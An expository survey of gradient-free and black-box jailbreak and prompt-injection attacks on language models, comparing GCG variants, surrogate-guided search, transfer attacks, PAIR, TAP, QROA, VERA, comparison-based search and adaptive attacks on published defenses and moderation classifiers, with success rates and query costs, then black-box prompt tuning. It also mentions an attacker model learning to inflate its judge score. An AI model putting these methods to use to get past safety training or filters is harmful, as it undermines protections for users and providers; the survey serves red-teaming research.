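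The gradient carries some information about which tokens to change. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) tracked 1,000 rounds of GCG and found that the most successful swaps usually replaced tokens whose own gradient value was positive.

Correcting the gradient also helps. Each block of a language model adds the result of its own computation to a copy of its input, and the gradient flows back along both routes. Li and colleagues found that in most blocks the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions. When they halved the contribution from the block's own computation, the share of suffixes that made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the exact target text rose from 54% to 72%. A second correction raised it to 87%. Shrinking the other contribution instead reduced the share to zero. These changes would not have affected a search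 that ignored the gradient, so the shortlist matters.

The shortlist doesn't have to be exact, though. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from a model's internal activations. They then ran GCG with the predicted gradient in the first stage and true losses in the second. The table gives the attack's success rate on two standard collections of harmful requests.

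| Model | Test set | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% |

The differences are within the margin of error. But when Ciosek and colleagues changed the embeddings directly, in ten small gradient steps, the success rate on Qwen2.5-3B was 72.1% with the exact gradient and 18.7% with the predicted one. They suspect that errors build up from step to step. In GCG, the checking stage discards most bad suggestions before they can affect the result.

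Fitting the formula requires internal activations and real gradients, so this isn't an API attack. But it suggests that an attacker who can check candidates can use a fairly crude method to propose them. The crudest method is to propose them at random.

### Removing the gradient altogether

Hayase and colleagues ran that test in 2024. Their task was harder than an ordinary jailbreak, where any compliant answer counts, because the model had to produce a specific harmful string from a set of 574, word for word. An attacker might want this if, for example, the model's output goes straight to other software as a command.

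They first improved GCG's search. The original spreads its candidates over the whole suffix, so a batch of 512 tries about 26 tokens at each of 20 positions. Their version tries one replacement at each position, finds the position where the loss dropped most, and uses the rest of the round's queries there. They then compared three searches on Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023, by the number of loss queries each needed to reach the same success rate.

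| Search | Proposals come from | Query efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original GCG | Gradient | Baseline |
| Improved search | Gradient | About twice the baseline |
| Improved search | Random draws | About 30% better than the baseline |

The search without gradients beat the standard white-box attack, but it also had a better search rule. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which both use the improved search. If the original attack needed 1,000 queries, the improved search would need about 500 with the gradient and between 700 and 770 without it. By this measure, an attacker without the gradient needs roughly 1.5 times as many queries.

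That penalty is tiny compared with the factor of tens of thousands that continuous theory would suggest, and it is even below the "early" ratio of 4 in the invented example of hit rates. Random proposals were good enough often enough that testing a whole batch largely made up for the missing gradient.

The result comes from one small model with little resistance to attack. It is also measured in loss evaluations, each of which may take several API requests, depending on which probabilities the provider reveals.

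### Letting a surrogate write the shortlist

An attacker without the target's gradient can also use a different model, called a surrogate, to choose which changes to test. Hayase and colleagues did this against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model that OpenAI sold through its API. Their surrogate was Mistral 7B, an open-weight model they ran themselves. In each round, they used Mistral to score 8,192 random single-token changes and paid to test only the best 32, or one in 256, on GPT-3.5.

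The attack was allowed up to one dollar of API use per target string. It succeeded on 79.6% of the 574 strings within ten cents each, and on 86.0% within twenty. The search began from a prompt that already contained the target text, and since the model tended to continue repetitions, the model produced 161 of the strings before any optimization. Excluding those, the search succeeded on about 72% of the strings within ten cents and 81% within twenty.

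The starting point mattered a great deal. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, they tested the first 20 strings and succeeded on only two. They contrast this with image attacks, where the starting point hardly matters. A smooth image classifier gives useful feedback almost everywhere, but a random string of tokens may be so far from a useful one that few single-token changes make a noticeable difference.

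Long targets were also difficult. With a 20-token prompt, the attack succeeded on 97.9% of targets of 20 tokens or fewer, but the rate dropped steeply for longer ones. A long target doesn't fit into the starting prompt, and a short prompt may have too few adjustable tokens to determine a long output. The 39 long targets that had failed all succeeded when rerun with 40-token prompts and a budget of two dollars each.

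Noise was negligible here, though it can ruin optimization when an attacker has to estimate probabilities from sampled text. Hayase and colleagues scored the same prompt 1,000 times and found that the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068, while the losses of the best and worst candidates they kept at any time usually differed by at least 3. Randomness mattered more at the end, when only about 90% of the successful prompts worked again on retesting.

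How much a surrogate helps depends on how closely it resembles the target. In tests on open models with a much larger query allowance, the search had a 79.1% success rate on Vicuna 7B when the target served as its own surrogate. The rate fell by about half, to 38.8%, when the surrogate was Vicuna 13B, a model from the same family. A shortlist from a poorly matched surrogate might be worse than random proposals, because it can exclude good swaps that random draws would eventually find. The experiments don't settle this, because the random search used a different rule for choosing positions.

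OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and changed the API features that made its probabilities easy to reconstruct. The same paper reported evading two moderation classifiers, one of them OpenAI's, almost every time using only their scores.

### Cruder ways to search with scores

Howe and colleagues tested a much simpler baseline, a random-token attack that appends ten random tokens and redraws all ten until the model makes a mistake. They allowed it up to 1,280 tries. Against the same models, they ran GCG for two to ten rounds of 128 candidates, so it got at most the same number of evaluations. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses the same baseline with 500 tries.

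The random-token attack lacks the gradient and also never builds on a partial success, so if it does worse than GCG, either could be the reason. Gradient-free GCG keeps every improvement it finds, so it is a much better stand-in for a competent attacker with score access. Ciosek and colleagues give a similar warning about their random baseline, which makes a single draw per request. With Qwen2.5-3B, that baseline succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench requests, compared with 49.4% for GCG.

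Howe and colleagues did find signs that GCG discovers weaknesses that random-token attacks miss. They trained classifiers to resist random-token attacks and then attacked them with GCG. GCG's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. The small models were still very vulnerable, and larger models improved less.

Their study also gives a way to think about a modest loss of efficiency. Across models and attacks, success rose smoothly with the computation spent. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the computation, their fits have the form

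ρ / (1 − ρ) = c κᵃ

where c and a depend on the model, the task and the attack. With a = 0.5, for instance, four times the computation doubles the odds of success. On a curve like this, an attacker who loses a constant factor by working without gradients can buy it back with more queries. The curve has no cliff where the attack suddenly stops working.

Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion published a better gradient-free method in 2024, a random search on logprobs. It changes part of a suffix at random and keeps the change if it raises the logprob of a desired opening. They used it to jailbreak leading models of the time. This is easier than producing an exact string, because only the first words of the answer need to become likely and many different answers count as a success. Hayase and colleagues note that the method does not succeed at their stricter task.

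Genetic algorithms did very badly at that task. AutoDAN, a 2023 attack that creates new prompts by recombining and altering old ones, is highly effective at ordinary jailbreaks. Hayase and colleagues tested it on their exact strings, with Vicuna 7B as the target and the same loss to minimize. One version succeeded on 1 of 574 strings and the other on none, although AutoDAN's suffixes were about 70 tokens long and theirs were only 20. AutoDAN's default settings used about as many queries as 128 rounds of their search, which could run for 500, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.2% and 79.1%. Both searches used the same scores, so the problem was how AutoDAN generated candidates.

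Newer work looks for better candidates without using the target's gradient. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes readable changes using a diffusion language model, which fills in text in any order rather than left to right. The paper reports that this works against safety-trained models without direct gradient access. Readability is also an advantage because simple filters can detect the gibberish that GCG produces.

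### Sending a finished suffix

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes a suffix entirely on a surrogate model, with full access to that model's gradients, and then sends the suffix to the target. The search needs no scores from the target and no queries to it, so each attempt takes a single query.

Zou and colleagues built suffixes on Vicuna models and used them to jailbreak GPT-4 in 46% of cases, Google's Bard in 66% and Claude in 2%. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* found that a GCG suffix can transfer even when the attacker optimizes it on a single model and a single harmful request.

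More recent results vary just as widely. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (*Breadth Beats Depth*, 2026) optimized suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on seven other models. With ordinary GCG, success ranged from 5.8% on Gemma-7B to 79.0% on Mistral-7B, with 44.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the newest commercial target. The prompts also contained a fixed instruction about how to answer, which may explain some of the success.

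Another reason high transfer rates need a baseline is that the target model may already answer many harmful requests without a suffix. Zhang and Wei moved GCG suffixes between Vicuna and Mistral. On Mistral they recorded 46.0% success, but the model had answered 42.5% of the harmful requests with no suffix. On Vicuna, the suffixes raised the rate from 3.0% to 11.3%. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which is a generous standard. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG's success rate on a small Qwen model was 93.3% under a similar check but 62.6% under a stricter AI judge.

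In experiments by Hayase and colleagues, transfer failed when the attacker wanted one exact output. Suffixes optimized without feedback from the target model produced none of the desired strings on any of the four models tested, including a Vicuna model attacked with suffixes from another Vicuna model. One suffix may disrupt refusals in several models because refusing is a broad behavior they learn from similar kinds of training, but the probability of a particular 15-token string depends on the details of one model's weights. Querying the target raised the success rate with the Vicuna 13B surrogate from zero to 38.8%.

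### Where the gradient still pays

Results on the hardest tests fit the earlier hit-rate calculation, in which the gradient helped most once improvements had become rare. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 existing attacks, some of them gradient-free, using the same amount of computation for each. Each attack had to make a model output ten random tokens using a 15-token suffix. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit and are never a natural thing to say, so the attack has to rely on optimization. The strongest existing method combined a descendant of GCG with the gradient correction from Li and colleagues. Because the gradient takes up so little of GCG's computation, equal computation allows nearly the same number of candidate checks, and the gradient's advantage is probably real.

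*Claudini* then had AI agents design better attacks, and the best one reached a loss about ten times lower than the best-tuned existing method. The Vicuna comparison used the 2023 version of GCG as its baseline. White-box attacks have improved a great deal since then, so an attacker without gradients would have to match a stronger method today. Some of this progress doesn't depend on gradients, however. Most of it came from recombining and tuning earlier methods, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to restart progress when the search gets stuck, which need only loss values.

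The same is true of the improvement in *Breadth Beats Depth*. It replaces one run of 500 rounds with ten runs of 30, then continues the four most promising for 50 more each. The total is still 500 rounds, but GCG's success rate on Llama-2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Restarting would be wasteful if the gradient reliably led to the best suffix. Choosing which runs to continue doesn't require a gradient, so an attacker with score access could use the same scheme, although Xiao and colleagues tested it only with gradients.

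Gradients can add little when a score-based search has already done well. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) used a greedy search to find phrases that make a language model grade a text too favorably. The paper then tried to improve four of these phrases with GCG, but one got only marginally better and three got worse. Two of the four had already raised the text's average rank almost to first place, leaving hardly any room for improvement.

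On some newer models, both kinds of attack do badly. Tan and colleagues ran GCG with full access to the weights of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and succeeded on 4.0% of standard harmful requests. They tried only about 20,000 candidates per attack instead of 256,000, so an attacker with a larger budget would probably do better. The rates were 39.9% on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 62.6% on a Qwen model half that size, but these models differ in training as well as size. Ciosek and colleagues got 0% on Qwen3-4B with both exact and predicted gradients, which shows that their attack was too weak for that model, but not whether queries could replace gradients.

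An attacker with exact scores, a good starting prompt and a goal that many outputs would satisfy can therefore expect to lose little without the gradient, perhaps needing twice as many queries. A close surrogate can reduce the number of paid queries further. The loss is likely to grow when the target text is unnatural, when no good starting point exists, or when the model's training has removed the easy improvements. In those cases the gradient's rough shortlist saves many failed tries, but the Vicuna result is a poor basis for estimating how many it saves.

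## What can be optimized when the API returns only text or a refusal?

When a model returns only text, comparing two prompts by how often they succeed can take thousands of queries. The wording of failed replies can be more useful. A blunt refusal and a vague answer that leaves out the dangerous details are both failures, but a reader can tell which came closer. If a program can score replies this way, the attacker can again use random search, evolution and other gradient-free methods. Researchers have used a separate model to do the scoring and, more recently, the target model itself.

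### Scoring replies with a second model

Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, define the objective as the average score of the replies to a prompt x:

S(x) = E[f(x, t)]

Here t is a reply sampled from the target, and E is the average over possible replies. The score f, between 0 and 1, comes from a separate classifier, usually called a judge, that rates how fully the reply complies with the harmful request. The attacker runs the judge, so the API doesn't have to return any numbers.

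A judge's score is noisier than a logprob because each reply is a random draw, and the score can also be wrong. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time, but it counted 16% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted only 7% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks but missed 47% of the real ones. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to understate their success rates rather than overstate them.

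Optimization makes such errors worse, since a long search favors prompts that the judge scores too highly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker model they were training learned to raise its score without achieving the goal, so they checked all their reported attacks by hand.

### Letting a language model propose the next prompt

Besides a score to rank candidates, the attacker needs a way to generate good ones. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a method by Chao and colleagues, uses another language model for this. This attacker model writes a prompt in ordinary language, the target replies, and the judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, the attacker model uses the prompt, the reply and the verdict to write a new version. PAIR therefore relies on the attacker model's knowledge of language to find promising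 candidates, where GCG uses a gradient shortlist.

PAIR ran up to 30 conversations of three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries per harmful request. The table gives its results on 100 requests. The published averages cover only successful searches, so the last column adds 90 queries for each failed search.

| Target | Success rate | Queries per success, as published | Queries per success, with failed searches |
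|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | none |

PAIR almost always failed against Claude Instant, but when it succeeded, it needed fewer queries on average than it did against GPT-4. That average can be low simply because the few requests that worked were easy ones.

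Chao and colleagues contrast these counts with about 256,000 queries for GCG. That figure covers a full GCG run, including any queries after the first success, so it overstates the difference. The success rates are more informative. GCG, which had access to the weights, succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna and 2% against Llama-2, compared with 88% and 4% for PAIR. PAIR could rewrite the whole request, while GCG could only add a short suffix, and this freedom apparently helped more than access to the gradient.

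*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). At each step, TAP writes several new versions of the prompt, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before TAP queries the target. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and an average of 37.7 queries for the best earlier method.

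They also removed each addition in turn. With only one new version per step, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the evaluator's pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full attack's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Pruning saves queries in the same way as the Mistral shortlist Hayase and colleagues used against GPT-3.5.

PAIR also did best with many short conversations, each allowing at most two rewrites. Both results suggest that text-only attacks of this kind succeed largely by trying a wide range of plausible prompts, and less by gradually improving any single prompt as gradient descent would.

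### Learning from earlier replies

PAIR doesn't train its attacker model, so what the model learns about one request is lost when it starts on the next. Other methods use the replies as training data.

QROA (Jawad and colleagues) trains a small neural network to predict how the judge will score a suffix. In each round, it makes many random token changes, uses the network to choose the most promising, sends only those to the target and trains the network on the results. Part of the network comes from an open language model that represents related tokens in similar ways, so each result also improves the predictions for similar suffixes. The network also reduces noise by averaging over many related results, so QROA can use a single reply per query during the search and repeat a prompt 30 times only when checking a finalist.

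The table shows how success rose with the number of queries allowed per request. A suffix counts as successful if it works in at least 20% of repeated trials, which is a lenient standard.

| Queries allowed | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 16% | 66% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 18% | 80% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 76% | 20% | 90% | 42% |
| 30,000 | 84% | 24% | 92% | 44% |

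Starting from meaningless tokens takes many queries. QROA used hundreds of times as many as PAIR, and against GPT-4o mini the last 10,000 raised its success rate by only two percentage points. However, an attacker can reduce the number of queries per request by searching for one suffix that works on many requests. Jawad and colleagues optimized a suffix on 20 requests and tried it on 50 new ones. By the same lenient standard, it worked on 68% of the new requests with GPT-4 Turbo and 44% with GPT-4o mini, without any further search.

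Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, instead train the model that writes the prompts. Let q(x) be the probability that this attacker model writes prompt x. After a batch of N prompts, VERA changes the attacker model's weights in the direction

(1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) ∇log q(xᵢ)

Here f combines the judge's score with a term that rewards natural wording and one that discourages repeating the same prompt. The gradient comes from the attacker's own model, so the attacker can compute it exactly. The target only supplies the reply that the judge scores. The formula closely resembles the evolution strategy update.

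VERA allows an unusually direct comparison with GCG, a white-box attack, because Lochab and colleagues report results for both on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Across six open models, VERA succeeded on an average of 50% of requests and GCG on 40%. But the developers of one model, R2D2, had trained it specifically to resist GCG. Without R2D2, the averages are 47.7% and 47.1%, so VERA roughly matched the gradient-based attack.

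The average also doesn't show how far VERA trailed GCG on the models with the strongest safety training. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests against Llama-2-7B and VERA on 10.8%. On Llama-2-13B, the rates were 30.0% and 21.0%. Lochab and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals matters more when the model refuses reliably. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the gradient becomes more valuable as improvements become rarer. But GCG's results on Llama-2 vary widely between studies, and in the PAIR experiments it succeeded only 2% of the time.

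### Asking the target to compare two inputs

A judge has only the target's reply, which doesn't show how close the target came to giving a different one. Zhang and colleagues (October 2025, ICLR 2026) tried to get the target to state this in words.

Asking the model how confident it is, the obvious approach, can give too coarse a signal to guide a search. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read images, because they could check its answers against its true logits. They gradually altered a picture of a dog, using the logits to make sure that the model's confidence in "dog" fell. At each step they also asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, and it nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95. A search based on these ratings would detect no change at most steps, even while the logits showed steady progress.

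Comparisons worked much better. When asked which of two images was less likely to contain a dog, the model's answers followed the difference in the logits on average. It preferred the wrong image only when the logits were close. More often it failed to recognize an improvement, which wastes a query but doesn't undo any progress.

The attack built on this is a simple random search. It changes part of the input at random, prompts the target to choose which version is closer to the goal, and keeps the version the target picks. Zhang and colleagues tested it for jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 200 queries each. Where the API provided logprobs, they also ran a search guided by them for comparison.

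| Target | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with comparisons | Mean queries, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

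Text-only access did as well as score access on three of these models and much better on GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and colleagues think the logprob search did badly on GPT-4.1 mini because it optimized directly for an agreeable opening, which may have triggered the model's defenses. Logprobs are exact, but the probability of a particular opening isn't quite what the attacker wants to maximize.

Five or six random changes can't amount to much of a search, but all these runs started from suffixes that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion had designed by hand for particular models. GPT-4 Turbo complied with more than half of the requests before the search began. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with random starting suffixes on two models. Results for Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, with 100% success and 16.6 queries on average. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, success fell from 100% to 78% and the average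 query count rose to 27.9.

It is also somewhat unclear how much the comparisons contributed, because the only baselines were the unoptimized prompt and the logprob search. Neither measures how often a few random changes would have succeeded if the attacker had kept them without using the comparisons. The comparisons probably did help on Claude Sonnet 3.5, where the starting prompts never worked, but measuring by how much would require such a control.

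The attack also requires the target model to make comparisons. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to do so during jailbreak attempts, so the search had no feedback to guide it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could train other models to refuse as well, though this might make them less useful for legitimate comparisons.

GPT-4o mini did answer when the goal was prompt injection. On 56 tasks in which a document contained a malicious instruction, the comparison search raised the success rate from 32.1% to 87.5%, and the logprob search raised it to 85.7%. On GPT-4o, the rates were 75.0% with comparisons and 76.8% with logprobs. The two methods differed by only one task on each model, so hiding the logprobs would have given almost no protection. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, which doesn't offer logprobs, comparisons raised the success rate from 26.8% to 62.5%. An attacker can make all the comparisons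 through their own account and show the victim's system only the finished text.

Images were much harder. Zhang and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries for each of 57 pictures to try to make ten models miss the main object. Comparisons alone succeeded on 5% to 51% of the pictures, depending on the model. Transfer attacks, which use images optimized on other models and need no search on the target, did better on nine of the ten models. Starting the search from a transferred image often did better still, and on Claude Opus 4 it raised success from 31.6% to 64.9%.

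Logprobs also made image attacks much more successful, raising the success rate from 47.4% to 82.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 50.8% to 87.7% on GPT-4o mini. Only one of the six models that provided logprobs was harder to attack with them. Logprobs probably help because changing a small patch of an image moves the logits only slightly, and the model's comparisons are least reliable when the differences are small.

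### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues argue that better models are more vulnerable to this attack because they make better comparisons. Their clearest evidence comes from the Qwen models, where the attack's success rate on images rose from 5.3% at 3 billion parameters to 21.0% at 7 billion and 47.4% at 72 billion. The smallest model always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the two, so its answers gave the search no information. The larger Llama model also took fewer queries to jailbreak than the smaller one.

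Most of the other evidence is weak or points the other way. Results for the two Llama vision models differed by one picture out of 57. Among the commercial models, the attacks fooled GPT-5 mini less often than the older GPT-4o mini (35.1% compared with 50.8%), and Claude Opus 4 less often than the much smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 (26.3% compared with 45.6%). In the jailbreak tests, success fell from 100% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 40% on Claude Sonnet 4, and the average number of queries rose sixfold.

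This attack works only if the model is capable enough to compare two inputs. Above that level, the results don't show that greater capability makes a model more vulnerable. Newer models also differ in safety training and image processing, which could easily outweigh any improvement in their comparisons.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) finds the opposite trend for attacks in which one language model writes prompts for another. It measures capability by the share of questions a model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and converts this share p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's, the typical relationship is

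log-odds of success = 1.73δ − 0.79

An attacker as capable as its target would succeed about 31% of the time. If the attacker scored 50% on the exam and the target 73%, δ would be about −1 and the success rate about 7%. If the scores were reversed, the success rate would be about 72%. A fixed attacker therefore becomes less effective as targets improve, and the paper predicts the same for human attackers.

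Both findings could be right, because a comparison attack makes random changes and uses the target model to judge them. The attacker doesn't need to be clever, and the judging improves as the target does. But a newer model can still be much harder to attack this way, as Claude Sonnet 4 was.

### Fewer queries and stronger defenses

Recent attacks that write prompts in ordinary language need even fewer queries than PAIR and TAP. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its own method, 9.5 and 11.7 for two other recent ones, 26.4 for TAP and 35.3 for PAIR. The figures for TAP and PAIR include calls to the attacker's own model, which the target's provider would never see, while the 7.9 excludes calls to the judge.

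An average query count over successful attacks can leave out many failures, so a success rate under a fixed query limit is more useful. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, allowed only 25 queries per request and succeeded on 84% of requests with GPT-4o and 94% with GPT-3.5. They set a tight limit because providers cap usage and may suspend accounts after repeated failed attempts. Both models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how many queries a current model would require.

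Nasr and colleagues tested whether 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection would stop an attacker who adapted to them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often because they used only a fixed list of old attacks or ran a standard method such as GCG without adjusting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

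Several of these results needed only the API's text output. For prompt injection, one language model proposed changes after reading the target's earlier responses, and another rated each attempt from 1 to 10. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defenses that add protective instructions to the prompt, but this search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the search raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

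Other attacks in the study had more information. The search against four filters had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its decision, and succeeded more than 90% of the time on three of them and 71% on the fourth. GCG was used against only one of the 12 defenses and succeeded 96% of the time. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning reached 98% on the same defense without gradients from the target, though the score guiding it included the probabilities the target assigned to harmful text. Nasr and colleagues describe current gradient-based attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly, even to researchers who have the weights.

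The study doesn't show how much computation an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on it because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken at all.

In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people collectively succeeded on every task in a selected set, while automated search succeeded on 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would do better than the program. But it shows that a model can withstand automated search and still have weaknesses that people can find by querying it.

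### When only one bit comes back

A filter that reports only "flagged" or "not flagged" provides no text for a judge or an attacker model to use. Nasr and colleagues avoided scoring attempts only as successes or failures because that would have made their search little better than random guessing.

One bit per query can still be enough if the attacker sends a very large number of queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that an automated search defeated two deployed classifier systems this way. The search used 660,000 queries and $330 for one system and 800,000 queries and $210 for the other, on accounts exempt from bans. The two companies behind these systems have since added defenses against the attack, and AISI says an ordinary account would probably have been banned for sending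 so many flagged requests.

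## Can optimized prompts stand in for fine-tuning?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that an application places before every user's message. Like fine-tuning, it can change how a model handles a whole class of requests, so a customer who finds a good enough system prompt may not need to retrain the model. To substitute for fine-tuning, the prompt has to raise average performance over many inputs, including inputs that weren't used to optimize it, whereas a jailbreak only has to produce one forbidden answer.

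### Searching over vectors instead of words

In *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) searched directly over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, allowing values that match no real token. Researchers call the result a soft prompt, as opposed to a hard prompt of ordinary tokens. An optimizer can adjust a soft prompt by tiny amounts instead of jumping from one token to another.

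The soft prompt in their experiments had 50 positions with 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 numbers in total. That is far too many for CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its cloud of candidates, because the shape alone would have about 1.3 billion adjustable numbers. Sun and colleagues therefore considered only soft prompts of the form

p = p₀ + Az

where p₀ holds the embeddings of 50 randomly chosen tokens, z is a list of 500 numbers, and A is a random matrix that turns those 500 numbers into 51,200. The matrix stays fixed, and the search adjusts only z. In each round, CMA-ES proposes 20 versions of z. The customer computes the 20 soft prompts and sends each one to the API with the training examples. The API returns logits for the possible answers, from which the customer computes the loss, and CMA-ES moves toward the versions with the lowest loss. The budget of 8,000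 API calls allowed 400 rounds.

This can work only if good soft prompts are common enough that a random 500-dimensional slice of the space passes close to one. Earlier research on effective dimension made that plausible by showing that adjusting a few hundred numbers, spread at random over all of a model's weights, could reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that fills in blanks in a text. They rephrased each task as a blank to fill in. For example, the model classified a film review by choosing between "great" and "bad". Each task had only 16 training examples per category. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the paraphrase task, where it gives F1, a related measure.

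| Task | Hand-written prompt | Black-Box Tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 79.8 | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 89.7 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 77.0 | 81.5 | 86.4 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 41.3 | 87.8 | 98.0 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 67.4 | 61.6 | 77.4 |
| Logical inference (SNLI) | 31.1 | 46.6 | 54.6 |
| Logical inference (RTE) | 51.6 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
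| Average | 62.6 | 73.0 | 78.9 |

Black-Box Tuning beat full fine-tuning only on the film reviews. The paper's claim to have beaten full fine-tuning overall rests on a second version, which averaged 83.9. For the three tasks that compare two sentences, this version started from a soft prompt already trained on MNLI, a public dataset of inference questions, while full fine-tuning did not get this extra training. Accuracy improved on all three, and about half of the total gain came from SNLI, where accuracy rose from 46.6% to 83.8%.

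A fairer comparison is with soft prompts trained by gradient descent, which averaged 63.5 without the head start and 74.4 with it. The gradient-free search beat both. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfitted the few training examples, and restricting the search to 500 dimensions may also have helped it avoid overfitting. The result is weak evidence about tasks with plenty of data, where overfitting is less of a problem.

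The 8,000 calls also understate the work, because each call carried the entire training set. That was 32 examples for a task with two categories and 224 for DBPedia, which has 14 categories. The model therefore processed between 256,000 and 1.8 million examples per task, and an API that accepts one input per request would count each example as a query.

Black-Box Tuning gave discouraging results on a larger model. In *CBP-Tuning*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-2-7B and found that it improved accuracy on one of four commonsense datasets, by 9 points, but lowered the average across all four by 6. Their own method, which relies on the provider's help, did better. The provider uses gradients to train a small network that produces soft prompts for a broad field such as medicine, and the customer then searches over 500 numbers that adjust the network's output. On Llama-2-7B,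 the customer's search added 9.2 points on commonsense questions and 4.4 on medical ones.

A customer can use either method only if the API accepts embedding vectors. The chat APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic accept only text and media such as images, which the provider then converts into embeddings. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) mentions calls for commercial services to accept embeddings directly. Black-Box Tuning also needs logits or probabilities, which many of the newest models' APIs don't return, so it would work only with an unusually open API.

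### Letting a model rewrite the instructions

The best-known recent method for optimizing prompts in words is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto). *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares it directly with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and a gradient step makes the above-average ones more likely. The only outside information GRPO uses about each answer is its score. GEPA also uses text, such as the model's reasoning or the error message from a program that failed to run.

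GEPA starts with a simple prompt and tries it on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new version. GEPA tests the new version on the same few tasks. If it scores higher, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

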